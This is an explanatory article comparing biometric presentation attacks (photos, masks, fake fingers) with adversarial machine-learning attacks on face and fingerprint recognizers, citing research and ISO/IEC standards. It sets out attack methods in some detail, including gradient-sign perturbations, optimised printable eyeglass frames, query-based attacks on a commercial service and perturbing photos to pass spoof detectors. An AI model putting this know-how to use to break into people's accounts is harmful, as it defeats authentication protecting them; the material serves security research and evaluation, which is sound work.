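# How biometric spoofing and adversarial machine learning relate and differ

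## How biometric systems decide and where they can be attacked

Biometric systems automatically recognise people by their bodies or behaviour, using traits such as the face, fingerprints, iris or voice. Phones, banks and border posts use them alongside or instead of passwords and identity papers. Researchers in two fields study how to deceive these systems. Research on spoofing, which standards bodies call presentation attacks, developed around copies, such as a photograph held up to a camera, a mask, a recording or a fake finger. Adversarial machine learning started from the discovery that a small, calculated change to an image can make a trained model give a wrong answer, even when a person sees no difference. The two fields began to overlap when biometric systems began to rely on learned models, and researchers still disagree about whether spoofing and adversarial machine learning address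 one problem or two.

### From the sensor to the decision

Consider a customer who logs in to a bank with her face. At enrolment the bank's system took a picture of her, reduced it to a list of numbers and stored the list under her name. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Vocabulary — Part 37* (2022), the glossary that two international standards bodies maintain for the field, calls such a stored list a template. Months later she holds up her phone and claims to be the owner of the account. The system now has to verify that claim, which means comparing one new sample with one person's template. (Identification, a search through a whole database for a match, uses the same components.)

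The phone's camera is the sensor, which turns her face into a digital sample. Products differ in what happens next, but the order that Casula, Orrù and colleagues (2024) describe for fingerprint systems in *Realistic Fingerprint Presentation Attacks Based on an Adversarial Approach* also works for faces. The spoof detector first classes the sample as either an attack or bona fide, meaning that it comes from a real person using the system as intended. If the sample passes, a feature extractor reduces it to numbers. For a fingerprint, these often describe the minutiae, the points where ridges end or fork. For a face, they usually come from a neural network. According to Jain, Deb and Engelsma (2021), in *Biometrics*, a good extractor produces numbers that are far apart for two different people and close together for two pictures of the same person. The recognizer then computes a similarity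 score between the new numbers and the template, and the system accepts the claim if the score is high enough.

In symbols, let x be the sample, d(x) the spoof detector's score (higher meaning more probably bona fide) and s(x, T) the similarity between x and the template T. With thresholds u and t, the customer gets in when

d(x) ≥ u and s(x, T) ≥ t.

Unlike a password check, a biometric check cannot require an exact match, because no two samples of the same face agree exactly. According to Adler in *Biometric System Security*, the field's core challenge is that the algorithm must ignore cut skin, wrinkles, wet or dry fingers and changes in light while still responding to differences between individuals. The system therefore accepts a region of possible inputs, including many that no camera has ever recorded. An acceptance shows only that a score met a threshold and, as the ISO/IEC glossary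 notes, does not determine whether the claim is true.

Some spoof detectors use the same image as the recognizer, but ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection — Part 3* (2023), the standard for testing spoof detectors, notes that systems with spoof detection often contain additional sensors for specific properties of the trait. An attacker who alters only the image does not change the signals from those sensors.

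### Where an attacker can get in

Three IBM researchers, Ratha, Connell and Bolle, argued in *Secure User Authentication Using Automated Biometrics* (2001) that designers must prepare biometric systems for attacks from different sources, especially in unattended remote uses such as online shopping. The same group drew up a classification of attacks that later authors adopted. Martinez-Diaz, Fierrez-Aguilar and colleagues summarise it as eight types in *Hill-Climbing and Brute-Force Attacks on Biometric Systems* (2006). Type 1 attacks target the sensor, for instance with a fake finger. Types 3, 5 and 6 use malicious software to bypass the feature extractor, the recognizer or the template database. Types 2, 4, 7 and 8 target the channels between components, where the attacker reads data or inserts false data.

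The diagram in that 2006 paper has no spoof detector. Casula and colleagues place one directly behind the scanner and count nine attack points instead of eight. Point 1, the sensor, and point 2, the channel just behind it, keep their numbers. These two points matter most for comparing spoofs with calculated perturbations.

Anyone who can stand in front of a camera can try an attack at point 1, which is why Casula and colleagues regard it as the most concrete risk. However, the lens, lighting and sensor noise alter whatever the attacker presents before any model receives it. At point 2, the attacker sets the exact pixel values. The older form of attack there is replay, which Adler describes as subverting the connection between the sensor and the rest of the system and feeding in images of a legitimate user. Inserting a digital sample behind the sensor is now called an injection attack.

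Digital adversarial perturbations also enter at point 2. Casula and colleagues object that an attacker who already controls the channel could send a stolen original, such as a capture of the victim's real fingerprint, without any perturbation. This is a good reason to treat many digital results as theoretical until someone shows that the attacks also work when presented to the sensor. The objection is weaker when the attacker has only a copy that the spoof detector would catch, because the attacker then needs the perturbation to get past the detector.

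An attack can enter at one of the numbered points and exploit an error in a component further along. Adler's chapter deals with attacks on the processing inside the system and sets spoofing aside, yet some of the attacks it describes come in through the sensor. Someone who knows the extraction algorithm can present a sample with features that cause it to compute the wrong numbers. For example, a face finder that relies on locating two eyes will miss a person who covers one. Covering an eye exploits a specific weakness of a specific algorithm, without copying a trait or calculating anything. People who sort attacks by where they enter will therefore draw different boundaries from people who sort them by the component whose error they exploit.

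### What counts as a presentation attack

The ISO/IEC testing standard defines a presentation attack by where it happens and what it is for, as a presentation to the capture subsystem "with the goal of interfering with the operation of the biometric system". The attack need not involve a copy or a second person. The ISO/IEC glossary lists both impersonation and avoiding recognition as possible goals. It calls an attacker who tries to pass as somebody else a biometric impostor, and one who hides their own characteristics from the system a concealer. A traveller on a watchlist has a reason to conceal, as does someone who is forced to unlock a device and would prefer it to stay locked, an example given in the testing standard.

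Most presentation attacks use an artefact, which ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection — Part 1* (2023) defines as any artificial object or representation that carries either a copy of biometric characteristics or a synthetic pattern. Printing an adversarial perturbation and showing it to a sensor to deceive the system is therefore a presentation attack, but feeding in the same pixels at point 2 is not, because ISO/IEC restricts this series of standards to attacks at the capture device. In the dispute between the two fields, the official boundary is thus between sensor and channel, regardless of how the attacker produced the pattern.

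Attack instruments include deliberately altered fingerprints and fingers from dead bodies as well as artefacts. *Liveness* is therefore too narrow a name for what a spoof detector has to establish, since a person with altered ridges is alive. *A comprehensive survey of fingerprint presentation attack detection* treats liveness detection as a sub-category of presentation attack detection. A spoof detector cannot infer intent, as noted in the ISO/IEC glossary, and a system may be unable to tell an attacker from an honest user who presents a finger badly.

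### Goals and knowledge

Adversarial machine learning uses different terms for the same actors. An adversarial example is an input altered to make a model give a wrong output, and the alteration is called the adversarial perturbation. The standard demonstrations use changes too slight for a person to notice, but an attacker at an unattended scanner has less need to hide the changes.

An attacker can perturb the input to a recognizer for impersonation, raising its similarity to a victim's template until s(x, T) ≥ t, or for dodging, lowering its similarity to their own template until s(x, T) < t. These goals correspond to the impostor and the concealer. Some authors call dodging "evasion", but in machine-learning security that word commonly covers every input built to mislead a trained model in use, including impersonation. Adler considers hiding clearly easier than masquerading, because hiding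 only requires changing the features enough to confuse the system, while masquerading requires features close to one particular person's template.

An attacker facing a spoof detector usually wants d(x) ≥ u for a sample that comes from an artefact. An impostor with a fake finger has to satisfy both this condition and the recognizer's condition for a match, and the two can conflict. Casula and colleagues explain that a strong perturbation is more likely to survive the making of the artefact, but also more likely to destroy the minutiae that the recognizer needs for a match.

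The difficulty of an attack depends on what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows everything about the target model. A black-box attacker knows nothing about its internals but may be able to submit samples and see whether the system accepts them. Commercial products are closer to the black-box case because manufacturers keep the details secret, but secrecy gives limited protection. Adler notes that proprietary recognition algorithms often follow published research, and that an attacker may obtain a copy of the software and experiment on it offline.

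A black-box attacker can also use a substitute model to develop an attack. In the procedure of Casula and colleagues, the attacker trains a *surrogate* spoof detector (which the paper calls a "shadow" detector) and alters a fingerprint image until the surrogate classes it as bona fide. The attacker then tries the altered image on the unknown target. The attempt succeeds if the perturbation *transfers*, meaning that it also misleads a model it was not designed for. Casula and colleagues expect some transfer between fingerprint systems because the useful evidence probably lies along the ridges, however a given detector works.

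Standards bodies grade attackers on a broader scale. In the ISO/IEC testing standard, attack potential includes knowledge, proficiency, resources and motivation, so a skilled mask maker may rank as high as someone who has obtained the model.

### Counting the errors

Five error rates recur in the literature, and a hypothetical test of the bank's face system shows how they differ. In this test, the laboratory fixes the recognizer's threshold at t = 0.60, on a scale from 0 to 1, and does not change the spoof detector's threshold.

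| Rate | Trials | Errors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FMR (false match rate) | 10,000 comparisons between different people | 10 matches | 0.1% |
| FNMR (false non-match rate) | 1,000 comparisons of people with their own templates | 30 non-matches | 3% |
| BPCER (bona fide presentation classification error rate) | 500 bona fide presentations | 10 classed as attacks | 2% |
| APCER (attack presentation classification error rate), printed photos | 200 presentations | 8 classed as bona fide | 4% |
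| APCER, masks | 200 presentations | 40 classed as bona fide | 20% |
| IAPAR (impostor attack presentation accept rate), masks | 200 presentations | 30 accepted as the victim | 15% |

FMR and FNMR measure the recognizer alone, APCER and BPCER measure the spoof detector alone, and IAPAR measures the complete system. The masks' IAPAR is lower than their APCER because the recognizer rejected ten of the forty masks that got past the spoof detector, as they did not resemble the victim closely enough.

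APCER appears twice because ISO/IEC requires a separate figure for each species of artefact, a species being all artefacts made the same way. Pooling the photos and masks would give 48 errors in 400 presentations, or 12%, which is not the error rate for either species. The ISO/IEC testing standard illustrates this with two hypothetical systems, each tested against ten species. The first detects every attack from nine species and none from the tenth, for an overall detection rate of 90%. The second detects 85% of attacks from each species. The first system is less secure despite its higher average, because an attacker who learns of the tenth species gets in every time.

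Now let the laboratory move the recognizer's threshold and leave everything else as it was.

| Threshold t | FMR | FNMR | IAPAR, masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1% | 1% | 18% |
| 0.60 | 0.1% | 3% | 15% |
| 0.70 | 0.01% | 9% | 11% |

A stricter threshold accepts fewer strangers but rejects more rightful users. The spoof detector involves the same trade-off, since raising u lowers APCER and raises BPCER. Martinez-Diaz and colleagues measured a fingerprint recognizer from NIST, the US standards institute, on 1,350 comparisons of matching fingers and 22,350 of different ones. Both error rates would have been 1.48% at one threshold, but they chose a stricter one, which cut false acceptances to 0.10% and raised false rejections to 3.33%. A second recognizer, which ran on a smart card, had to reject 17.33% of rightful users to bring false acceptances down to about 0.16%.

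In the invented table, FMR falls a hundredfold from top to bottom, while the masks' success rate in the last column falls by well under half. The example is built this way because a good mask resembles the enrolled customer, so its scores lie among the customer's own rather than among strangers' scores. FMR measures accidental resemblance, or what Adler calls "zero-effort" attackers, and according to the ISO/IEC glossary, comparisons between different people do not accurately model a system that faces real impostors. A very low FMR is therefore not evidence that a system resists spoofing.

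A system could reach an IAPAR of zero by rejecting everyone. To expose this, the 2023 edition of the testing standard added a relative rate, the sum of IAPAR and the share of rightful users the complete system rejects. In the example, if the spoof detector and the recognizer err independently, that sum is about 21% at the loosest threshold, 20% at the middle one and 22% at the strictest. The two stricter settings differ much less on this measure than their FMRs suggest.

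APCER is also a less reliable forecast than FMR. Testers can expect a recognizer's error rates to stay roughly the same with a different group of people. Spoof detection lacks this stability, according to the ISO/IEC testing standard, because testers could easily define tens of thousands of species of fake fingerprint, and the rates for one set of artefacts may not apply to another. An APCER above zero proves only that the artefact can succeed, and a more practised tester might do better with it. The standard therefore includes a separate measure for the most successful species within a given attack potential, which gives the worst case among the attacks tried. Any test of adversarial robustness has the same problem, because attackers look for inputs that the test left out.

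### Three views of the relation

Some see copying a trait and exploiting a model as different problems. A good mask works because it looks like the victim, and it might also fool a human guard, whereas a perturbation depends on the errors of a learned function. Jain and colleagues ask separately whether a system resists spoofs and whether it resists perturbations. Others see a single problem, an adaptive attacker who studies the defence and searches for any input it wrongly accepts. In their view, it matters little whether that input was physically made or computed. A third view is that the distinction matters little in practice, because real attackers use whatever is simplest, which is seldom a calculated perturbation.

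Experiments can settle part of this question by testing whether a calculated change survives being made into an object and captured again by a sensor, and whether it still works on a spoof detector the attacker has never examined. Copying and exploiting would be harder to distinguish if one artefact deceived both the recognizer and the spoof detector, and easier if a defence stopped perturbations but not a new kind of mask. The argument from simplicity depends on how often a plain copy still gets through and how much more an attacker gains by calculating.

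## The view that copying a trait and exploiting a model are different problems

Suppose the bank replaced its recognizer with a perfect one that always correctly identifies whose face an image shows. Someone who held up a good photograph of the customer would still get into her account, because the image does show the customer. The identification would be correct, but the system would have mistaken a sheet of paper for a living face. An attacker who relied on a calculated perturbation would fail, because the perfect recognizer would still identify the face as the attacker's.

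The thought experiment separates two errors. A copy causes an *error about presence*, in which the system takes the pattern for the living trait of whoever is at the sensor, when it comes from an artefact. This is true even when a living person is wearing a mask, because the camera captures the mask and not their face. A perturbation causes an *error about identity*, in which the system attributes the pattern to the wrong person. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) describes the same contrast for faces. In a replay attack, the camera receives an old image of the authorised user. In an adversarial attack, subtle markings on someone's face might make a machine take them for another person, while a human observer would still recognise them. The two errors remain different even though a single threat model, such as that of Biggio and colleagues,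 can describe both attackers.

Tests of ordinary recognizers fit this account. In *Deeply Vulnerable*, Mohammadi, Bhattacharjee and Marcel (2017) tested deep neural network recognizers against public collections of presentation attacks. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time, and often more than 98%. They attribute this to the networks compensating for differences between a real face and a copy, which gives both similar scores. They add that vulnerability to copies has tended to rise with a recognizer's accuracy. *Detection of T-shirt Presentation Attacks in Face Recognition Systems* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from earlier tests with prints and replays. IAPAR was above 90% with few exceptions, the most notable being a recognizer that also rejected many rightful users. If copies worked by exploiting a recognizer's mistakes, more accurate recognizers should be harder to fool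 with them.

A less faithful copy differs from the real trait in ways a recognizer can detect. The T-shirt paper recounts a test of two commercial systems with custom silicone masks of eight people. IAPAR was at most 28.2% when the threshold let in 0.1% of strangers, and the systems rejected the masks when it let in 0.01%.

### How a small change adds up

A perturbation need not resemble anyone. The simplest case, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used to explain the effect, is a linear model. It multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results:

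f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b.

Let the attacker change each pixel by at most ε. Changing pixel i by δᵢ adds wᵢδᵢ to the score, so the best choice is to raise the pixel by ε where its weight is positive and lower it by ε where its weight is negative. In short, δ = ε·sign(w). Every pixel now pushes the score the same way, and the total gain is

ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = εmn,

where m is the average size of a weight. The gain grows with the number of pixels even though no single pixel changes by more than ε.

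For example, a linear detector might score images of 10,000 pixels, each with a value from 0 to 1, by giving each pixel a weight of +0.01 or −0.01. It accepts images that score above 0, and the attacker's image scores −1. The attacker moves every pixel by 0.02 in the direction that raises the score, which is about five of the 255 steps in an ordinary digital image. If every pixel stays within the scale, the score rises by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 2, to +1, and the detector accepts the image.

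If a coin toss decides the direction of each pixel's change instead, each change still adds or subtracts 0.0002, but the contributions mostly cancel. Their sum is typically about 0.02 in size (0.0002 × √10,000), a hundredth of the effect of the calculated change. Reaching the threshold by chance would take a sum fifty times the typical size. This is why a camera's random noise does not normally cause such errors, and why a tester who only adds noise will not find them.

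Goodfellow and colleagues tried the calculation on a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s. The model misclassified 1.6% of ordinary images and 99% of images perturbed with ε at 0.25. A person would see no obvious connection between the perturbation and the difference between a 3 and a 7.

Most recognizers are not linear, but the attacker can treat one as linear close to a given image. Let J(x, y) be the loss, a number that is high when the model gives the answer y little probability. For a small change δ,

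J(x + δ, y) ≈ J(x, y) + ∇ₓJ(x, y)·δ,

where the gradient ∇ₓJ lists how fast the loss changes with each pixel. The gradient now plays the part of the weights, and the best bounded change is the *gradient-sign step*:

x′ = x + ε·sign(∇ₓJ(x, y)).

Adding the step when y is the correct answer pushes the model away from that answer, as in dodging. To impersonate someone, the attacker sets y to that person's identity and subtracts the step.

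Because the gradient of a non-linear model changes along the way, one large step can overshoot. Kurakin and colleagues therefore took many small steps of size α and recomputed the gradient after each:

xₖ₊₁ = Clip(xₖ + α·sign(∇ₓJ(xₖ, y))), starting from x₀ = x.

The Clip operation moves any pixel that is more than ε from its original value, or outside the valid range, to the nearest permitted value. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) generalized this step to projection onto any permitted set of changes and started the attack from random points. They ran it from 100,000 starting points for each of five images. The final losses for each image were close together, with no extreme outliers, so they conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients will not do much better.

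The linear account is better supported as a method of attacking deep networks than as an explanation of why they are vulnerable. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports a direct test in which ordinary images and their perturbed versions lay in different linear regions of the network, and the network was less linear along the gradient-sign direction than along random ones. But whatever makes the networks vulnerable, the case for two problems requires only that the perturbation come from the model's own weights. If the bank changes its model, the best perturbation changes too, but a photograph of the customer still shows the customer's face.

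### What each attacker needs, and what would stop them

An attacker who copies a trait needs very little besides the victim's trait. *Introduction to Presentation Attack Detection in Face Biometrics and Recent Advances* (2021) describes face images as fairly easy to obtain. The chapter also reports that simple attacks that an ordinary person would easily notice fool most leading recognizers when they have no spoof detection.

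An attacker who computes an adversarial pattern needs a model to work from, and Tong, Chen and colleagues (2021) measured in *FACESEC* how much the quality of that model matters. They simulated patterned eyeglass frames on digital face images and tried to make five recognizers misidentify the wearer. The attack succeeded 98% to 100% of the time with full knowledge of the target, 26% to 90% with knowledge of only the network's design, and 3% to 28% with knowledge of only the training data. An attacker who knew neither had to rely on transfer from surrogate models and succeeded 3% to 23% of the time.

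Those recognizers chose among a fixed list of people they had been trained on. A bank's system instead compares a new face with a stored one. Against two recognizers of that type, the frames succeeded 79% and 54% of the time with no knowledge of the target. So, at least for dodging, the need for inside knowledge separates the two problems less clearly than the first set of figures suggests.

An attacker who calculates an input sometimes still needs the victim's trait. *ImU* (An, Yao and colleagues, 2023) points out that an attacker can impersonate someone on a fixed list without any picture of them, because the model already has an output for that person. To impersonate someone by raising a similarity score, the attacker needs a picture of that person to measure similarity against. Against the bank, an attacker using calculation would want both the customer's picture and a model.

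The repairs differ more clearly than the needs. Retraining the recognizer to identify faces better does nothing about the photograph, and Mohammadi and colleagues' results suggest that it may make matters worse. The bank needs evidence of another kind, for example from a sensor that responds to living tissue. Against perturbations, the obvious repair is to the model itself. Mądry and colleagues write the aim as

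minimise over θ the average of [ maximum over permitted δ of J(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where θ stands for the model's parameters. In practice, the trainer attacks the model, trains it on the resulting images and repeats. Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier cut one digit classifier's error on gradient-sign images from 89.4% to 17.9% by training on such images. Training on random noise of the same size left the error at 86% to 90%, as the coin-toss calculation would lead one to expect.

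Retraining protects a recognizer only against the kinds of changes the training covers. Tong and colleagues retrained all five fixed-list recognizers with a defence designed to resist eyeglass frames, then tested them with calculated colour grids on simulated face masks. The grids still succeeded more than 70% of the time against four of the five. A spoof detector can likewise fail when it meets an unfamiliar type of artefact, so the two repairs address different flaws but can fail in similar ways.

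### Glasses that copy no one

Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016), in *Accessorize to a Crime*, gave the best-known demonstration that a person can wear a perturbation. They first let a simulated attacker change any pixel of the face in a digital image. Every attempt at dodging and impersonation succeeded, with an average change of only 1.7 on the 255-step scale. They considered this impractical on a real face because printing and scanning a pattern introduced an average error of 22.9. So they confined the attack to a pair of glasses, about 6.5% of the image, and allowed larger changes there. In the linear example, an attacker who could change only 650 pixels instead of 10,000 would have to move each one by more than 0.15, rather than 0.01, to cross the threshold.

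For impersonation, they looked for the frame colours r that minimise

Σ L(f(x + r), c) + κ₁·TV(r) + κ₂·NPS(r).

The sum runs over several photographs x of the attacker, so one pattern works across small changes of pose and expression. The network's output f(x + r) gives a probability for each person it was trained to recognise, and the loss L is low when the probability for the victim c is high. For dodging, the attacker instead maximises the loss for their own identity. The constants κ₁ and κ₂ weight the other two terms.

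TV, the total variation, keeps the pattern smooth. It adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels:

TV(r) = Σ √[(rᵢ,ⱼ − rᵢ₊₁,ⱼ)² + (rᵢ,ⱼ − rᵢ,ⱼ₊₁)²].

Cameras do not capture abrupt jumps between pixels well, and real objects seldom have them. The non-printability score (NPS) keeps the colours within a printer's range. For one pixel of colour r, it is the product of the distances |r − p| to every printable colour p, which is zero if the pixel has one of those colours. The pattern's score is the sum over its pixels. The researchers minimised the whole expression by gradient descent, using the gradient itself rather than only its sign.

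The researchers attacked three networks with full knowledge of each. One was a published 39-layer network that recognised 2,622 celebrities, which they used only for digital tests. From it they derived two smaller networks that recognised 10 and 143 people, including the three researchers who would wear the glasses. These classified 97.43% and 96.75% of ordinary test images correctly. The three wearers stood at a fixed distance from a camera in a room without outside windows, keeping neutral expressions and changing pose slightly.

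| Recognizer | Wearer | Dodging | Impersonation target | Success | Success with a stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 people | Third author | 100% | Milla Jovovich | 87.87% | 48.48% |
| 10 people | Second author | 97.22% | First author | 88% | 75% |
| 10 people | First author | 80% | Clive Owen | 16.13% | 0% |
| 143 people | Third author | 100% | John Malkovich | 100% | 100% |
| 143 people | Second author | 100% | Colin Powell | 16.22% | 0% |
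| 143 people | First author | 100% | Carson Daly | 100% | 100% |

Without a threshold, the network names the most probable person on its list. The last column requires a probability of at least 0.85 or 0.90, depending on the network, which is closer to how a security system would work. At those settings the two networks still accepted about 92% of rightful users. The 80% in the table is for larger glasses, because the normal size never worked for that wearer against that network. Success also depended heavily on the pairing of attacker and victim. Copying a trait doesn't depend on who the attacker is, since anyone can hold up a photograph of Clive Owen.

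Sharif and colleagues also attacked a commercial recognition service without access to its internals. They repeatedly adjusted digital images of glasses, using the confidence scores the service returned. All four impersonations succeeded, after 25 to 134 queries on average, though nobody physically wore the glasses. An attacker who can query a model enough times may therefore not need to know how it works.

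"Accessorize to a Crime" contrasts its attack, which uses printed eyeglass frames, with spoofing. According to the paper, masks and photographs from social networks do fool recognizers, but bystanders would notice them and liveness detection largely stops them. None of the paper's experiments included a spoof detector, so the frames' advantage over masks is an inference. The inference is reasonable for a detector that looks for signs of life, because the wearer is alive, but a detector trained to recognize printed paper might well react to the frames.

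### What later tests found

Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2019), in *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives*, replaced the hand-written smoothness term with a neural network trained to generate eyeglass frames whose patterns both deceive the recognizer and resemble real glasses. Three people tested the frames against four recognizers, moving their heads in front of a camera. On average, dodging succeeded in 97% of video frames, compared with 67% for the 2016 method, and impersonation succeeded in 70%, compared with 31%. The impersonation figure somewhat overstates the attack's success, because in eight of the twelve pairings of wearer and recognizer, the attacker gave up on at least one randomly chosen victim and moved to another. With strict thresholds, four of the twelve impersonations never succeeded.

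The patterns were specific to the recognizers, but not completely. Of the frames that dodged one type of network, 20% to 52% also dodged another, depending on the networks. Generated glasses that were not calculated to fool the recognizer made it mistake the wearer for a chosen person at most about 1% of the time, so the error came from the calculated pattern and not from wearing glasses.

The 2019 experiments included a detector for adversarial inputs, which checked whether somebody had manipulated an image to mislead the recognizer. It did not check whether a living person was present. In its own test, it separated ordinary from adversarial images without error. Sharif and colleagues then calculated new digital patterns to fool both the detector and the recognizer, and these succeeded in 90% to 100% of attempts.

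The threat the glasses pose to a larger system is doubtful. An and colleagues designed a pair to fool a recognizer that could identify more than 2,600 people, whereas the wearers in 2016 were tested against recognizers that could identify at most 143. In their physical demonstration, which photographed the wearer in several poses, the recognizer never identified the wearer as the intended victim. This was a single demonstration by researchers promoting a rival method, but Sharif and colleagues had also found impersonation harder against their largest network.

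An and colleagues add that the glasses look strange and that visa photographs, for example, may not show accessories. In the 2019 study, 301 people judged whether frame designs were real. They accepted as real 61% of the real designs, 45% of the new method's designs for physical use and 34% of the older method's. An and colleagues instead used make-up, calculated to stay consistent across poses. When a cosmetology student applied it, the same recognizer identified the wearer as the victim in every picture shown.

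### Cases that do not fit the pairing

The glasses are a presentation attack by their point of entry, but the error they cause makes them an exploit of the model. They copy nobody, and the system correctly detects a living person but misidentifies who it is. Sorting attacks by the error is more useful for choosing a repair, since it predicts that a more robust recognizer would help and a better liveness test would not. The official accounting sorts them by point of entry, so a laboratory that included the glasses in its tests would count every undetected wearer towards the spoof detector's APCER, even though the recognizer made the mistake.

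Other attacks copy a trait without deceiving the system about whether a live person is present. *Detection of Makeup Presentation Attacks based on Deep Face Representations* (2020) describes attackers who make up their own faces to look like someone else. Their success rate was 17% at a false match rate of 1%, and 2% at a false match rate of 0.01%. The make-up succeeds only when the recognizer accepts a rough likeness, so a recognizer that is better at telling similar faces apart would help.

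Nguyen, Marcel and colleagues (2021), in *Master Face Attacks on Face Recognition Systems*, studied the reverse combination. They used an algorithm to generate faces that each match the templates of many different people. They suggest that these faces lie in crowded regions of the recognizer's feature space. In simulated presentation attacks, the faces generally still matched many people. A master face shown on a screen copies no particular victim, but a system that accepts it both matches it to the wrong person and mistakes a screen for a living face.

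| Attack | Copies the victim? | Living face at the sensor? | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of the victim | Yes | No | Presence |
| Calculated glasses | No | Yes | Identity |
| Make-up in the victim's likeness | Roughly | Yes | Identity |
| Master face on a screen | No | No | Both |

The hardest case for the view is an adversarial attack on the spoof detector itself, which requires no unusual object. The gradient calculation works on any model that produces a score, including a spoof detector, and the linear detector in the worked example could have been one. An attacker with a photograph of the customer could, in principle, add a perturbation that raises d(x) above its threshold and leaves the likeness intact. The result would be an error about presence, caused by a model misclassifying a pattern. The two errors still differ and occur in different components, but each can result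 from either copying or calculation. If a photograph gets past the bank's spoof detector, the bank knows which error occurred, but not whether the attacker made a better print or calculated a perturbation.

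## The view that both are evasion by an adaptive attacker

The bank may not need to know how the attacker made the picture. Whatever the method, the attacker wanted to be wrongly accepted, used what they knew about the system and changed what they could. *Adversarial biometric recognition* (Biggio, Fumera and colleagues, 2015) reviews biometric security from this point of view, applying a threat model from adversarial machine learning to faces and fingerprints. In that model, presenting a printed photograph and wearing glasses with a calculated pattern are both *evasion*, in the broad sense that includes impersonation.

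### Four parts of an attack

The model describes an attack by the attacker's goal, knowledge, capability and strategy. *Secure Machine Learning against Evasion and Poisoning Attacks* (Russu, 2017), a thesis by one of the review's authors, gives the details. The goal may be to get in as somebody else, lock rightful users out or extract private data such as templates, and the attacker may target one person or anyone. Knowledge covers the victim's trait and the system's sensor, algorithms, thresholds and stored templates. Capability covers where the attacker can interfere and whether this affects only one verification or also the templates.

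For a rational attacker, the strategy follows from the other three. Let θ stand for what the attacker knows, A for the attacks within their capability and g(a; θ) for how well an attack a serves the goal, as far as the attacker can tell. The best strategy is

a* = arg max g(a; θ), over all a in A,

meaning the attack in A with the highest g. The formula does not require a gradient, a small change or even a learned model. Russu gives the example of an attacker who has one fingerprint that the victim left behind and knows nothing about the system. The only g available to this attacker is the likeness between the fake and that print, so the best strategy is to make the most faithful copy possible. On this account, copying is what optimisation amounts to for someone who knows the trait but not the model.

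| | Printed photograph of the customer | Calculated glasses |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Be accepted as the customer | Be taken for a chosen person, or for anyone but oneself |
| Knowledge | The customer's face | The recognizer's internals, or the scores it returns |
| Capability | Show a print to the camera at verification | Show one's own face to the camera at verification, changing only the colours of the frames |
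| Strategy | Make the print as much like the face as possible | Choose the colours that most raise the victim's score, or most lower one's own |

When the wearer of the glasses wants to impersonate someone, the two attackers have the same kind of goal and the same point of entry. They choose different strategies because they differ in what they know and what they can change.

The knowledge row combines two kinds of knowledge that the separate view distinguishes. Russu credits some makers of fake fingers with perfect knowledge because the victims cooperated by providing their fingers. *Characterizing and evaluating adversarial examples for Offline Handwritten Signature Verification* (2019), which applies a similar model to signatures, uses the term for a white-box attacker. An attacker can have perfect knowledge in one sense and none in the other.

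The view also needs a broad definition of adversarial input. In *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, Biggio and Roli (2017) call it a misconception that such inputs must differ as little as possible from ordinary ones. Minimal changes are useful for measuring how sensitive a model is, but an attacker would rather use every change available to make the model as confident as possible in the wrong answer. Those changes may be limited to a region of the image instead of by amount, and Biggio and Roli cite the glasses as an example. A definition that required invisible changes would exclude both the glasses and the photograph.

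### A better face from three photographs

The 2015 review works through an attack that falls between the two columns of the table. As Russu describes it, the recognizer reduces each face image to a short list of numbers x by principal component analysis, which represents a face as a mixture of standard patterns. The system holds n templates of the customer, x₁ to xₙ, and scores a new face by its average similarity to them:

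s(x) = (1/n) Σ exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖).

A face identical to a template has a similarity of 1 to it, and the similarity falls towards 0 as the distance grows. The attacker does not have the templates. They do have n other photographs of the customer, perhaps from a social network, and they know how the system extracts features and computes the score. They can therefore put their own photographs x̂ⱼ in place of the templates and look for the face with the highest estimated score:

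x* = arg max (1/n) Σ exp(−‖x − x̂ⱼ‖).

Gradient ascent finds a solution, x*, by taking small steps along the gradient. Reversing the principal component analysis turns x* back into a picture the attacker can print.

In one example, three photographs scored 0.52, 0.46 and 0.56, and the calculated face scored 0.63. A system with a threshold of 0.60 would have rejected all three photographs and accepted the calculated face. The calculated face probably scored higher because each photograph has its own lighting and expression, while the calculated face is closer to what the photographs have in common.

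This is weak evidence of a practical threat, because it is one simulated example with no success rate across many victims and no spoof detector. Russu offers it to show how the threat model works. But it does make copying and exploiting hard to separate. The printed face still copies the customer, and a system that accepted it would wrongly treat the customer as present. Yet the printed face's advantage over an ordinary photograph comes from a calculation on the recognizer's formula.

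The review's second case is an attack on a face recognizer that updates its templates during use. The attacker shows the recognizer printed faces until the victim's template matches the attacker's own face. *Biometric Backdoors* (2019) later studied this attack on deep networks.

### Designers who attack their own systems

If attackers adapt, a designer who waits for them will always be one step behind. *Pattern Recognition Systems under Attack* (Roli, Biggio and Fumera, 2013) illustrates this with email. When filters began to analyse the text of spam, spammers put the text inside images. Filter makers added software to read text in images, and spammers obscured the images with noise. The paper calls this a reactive arms race and recommends a *proactive* one, in which the designer models an attacker, simulates the attack, measures the damage and repairs the system if necessary, all before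 release. Roli and colleagues accept that this cannot cover aspects of the attacker that the designer did not foresee, but they expect the next successful attack to take more time and skill.

A simulation of this kind can reveal a weakness to plain copies. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2017), in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, tested a system that asks for both a face and a fingerprint. Many people assumed that an attacker would have to fake both. The system computes one likelihood ratio for each trait, which is how much more common the observed score is among rightful users than among impostors. It accepts the claim if

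(ratio for the face) × (ratio for the fingerprint) ≥ t.

The study used scores from 517 people and simulated a perfect fake of one trait by giving each impostor a score from the victim. At a threshold where the system accepted 90% of rightful users and 0.1% of ordinary impostors, a perfect fake face let in 10% of impostors, and a perfect fake fingerprint let in about 70%.

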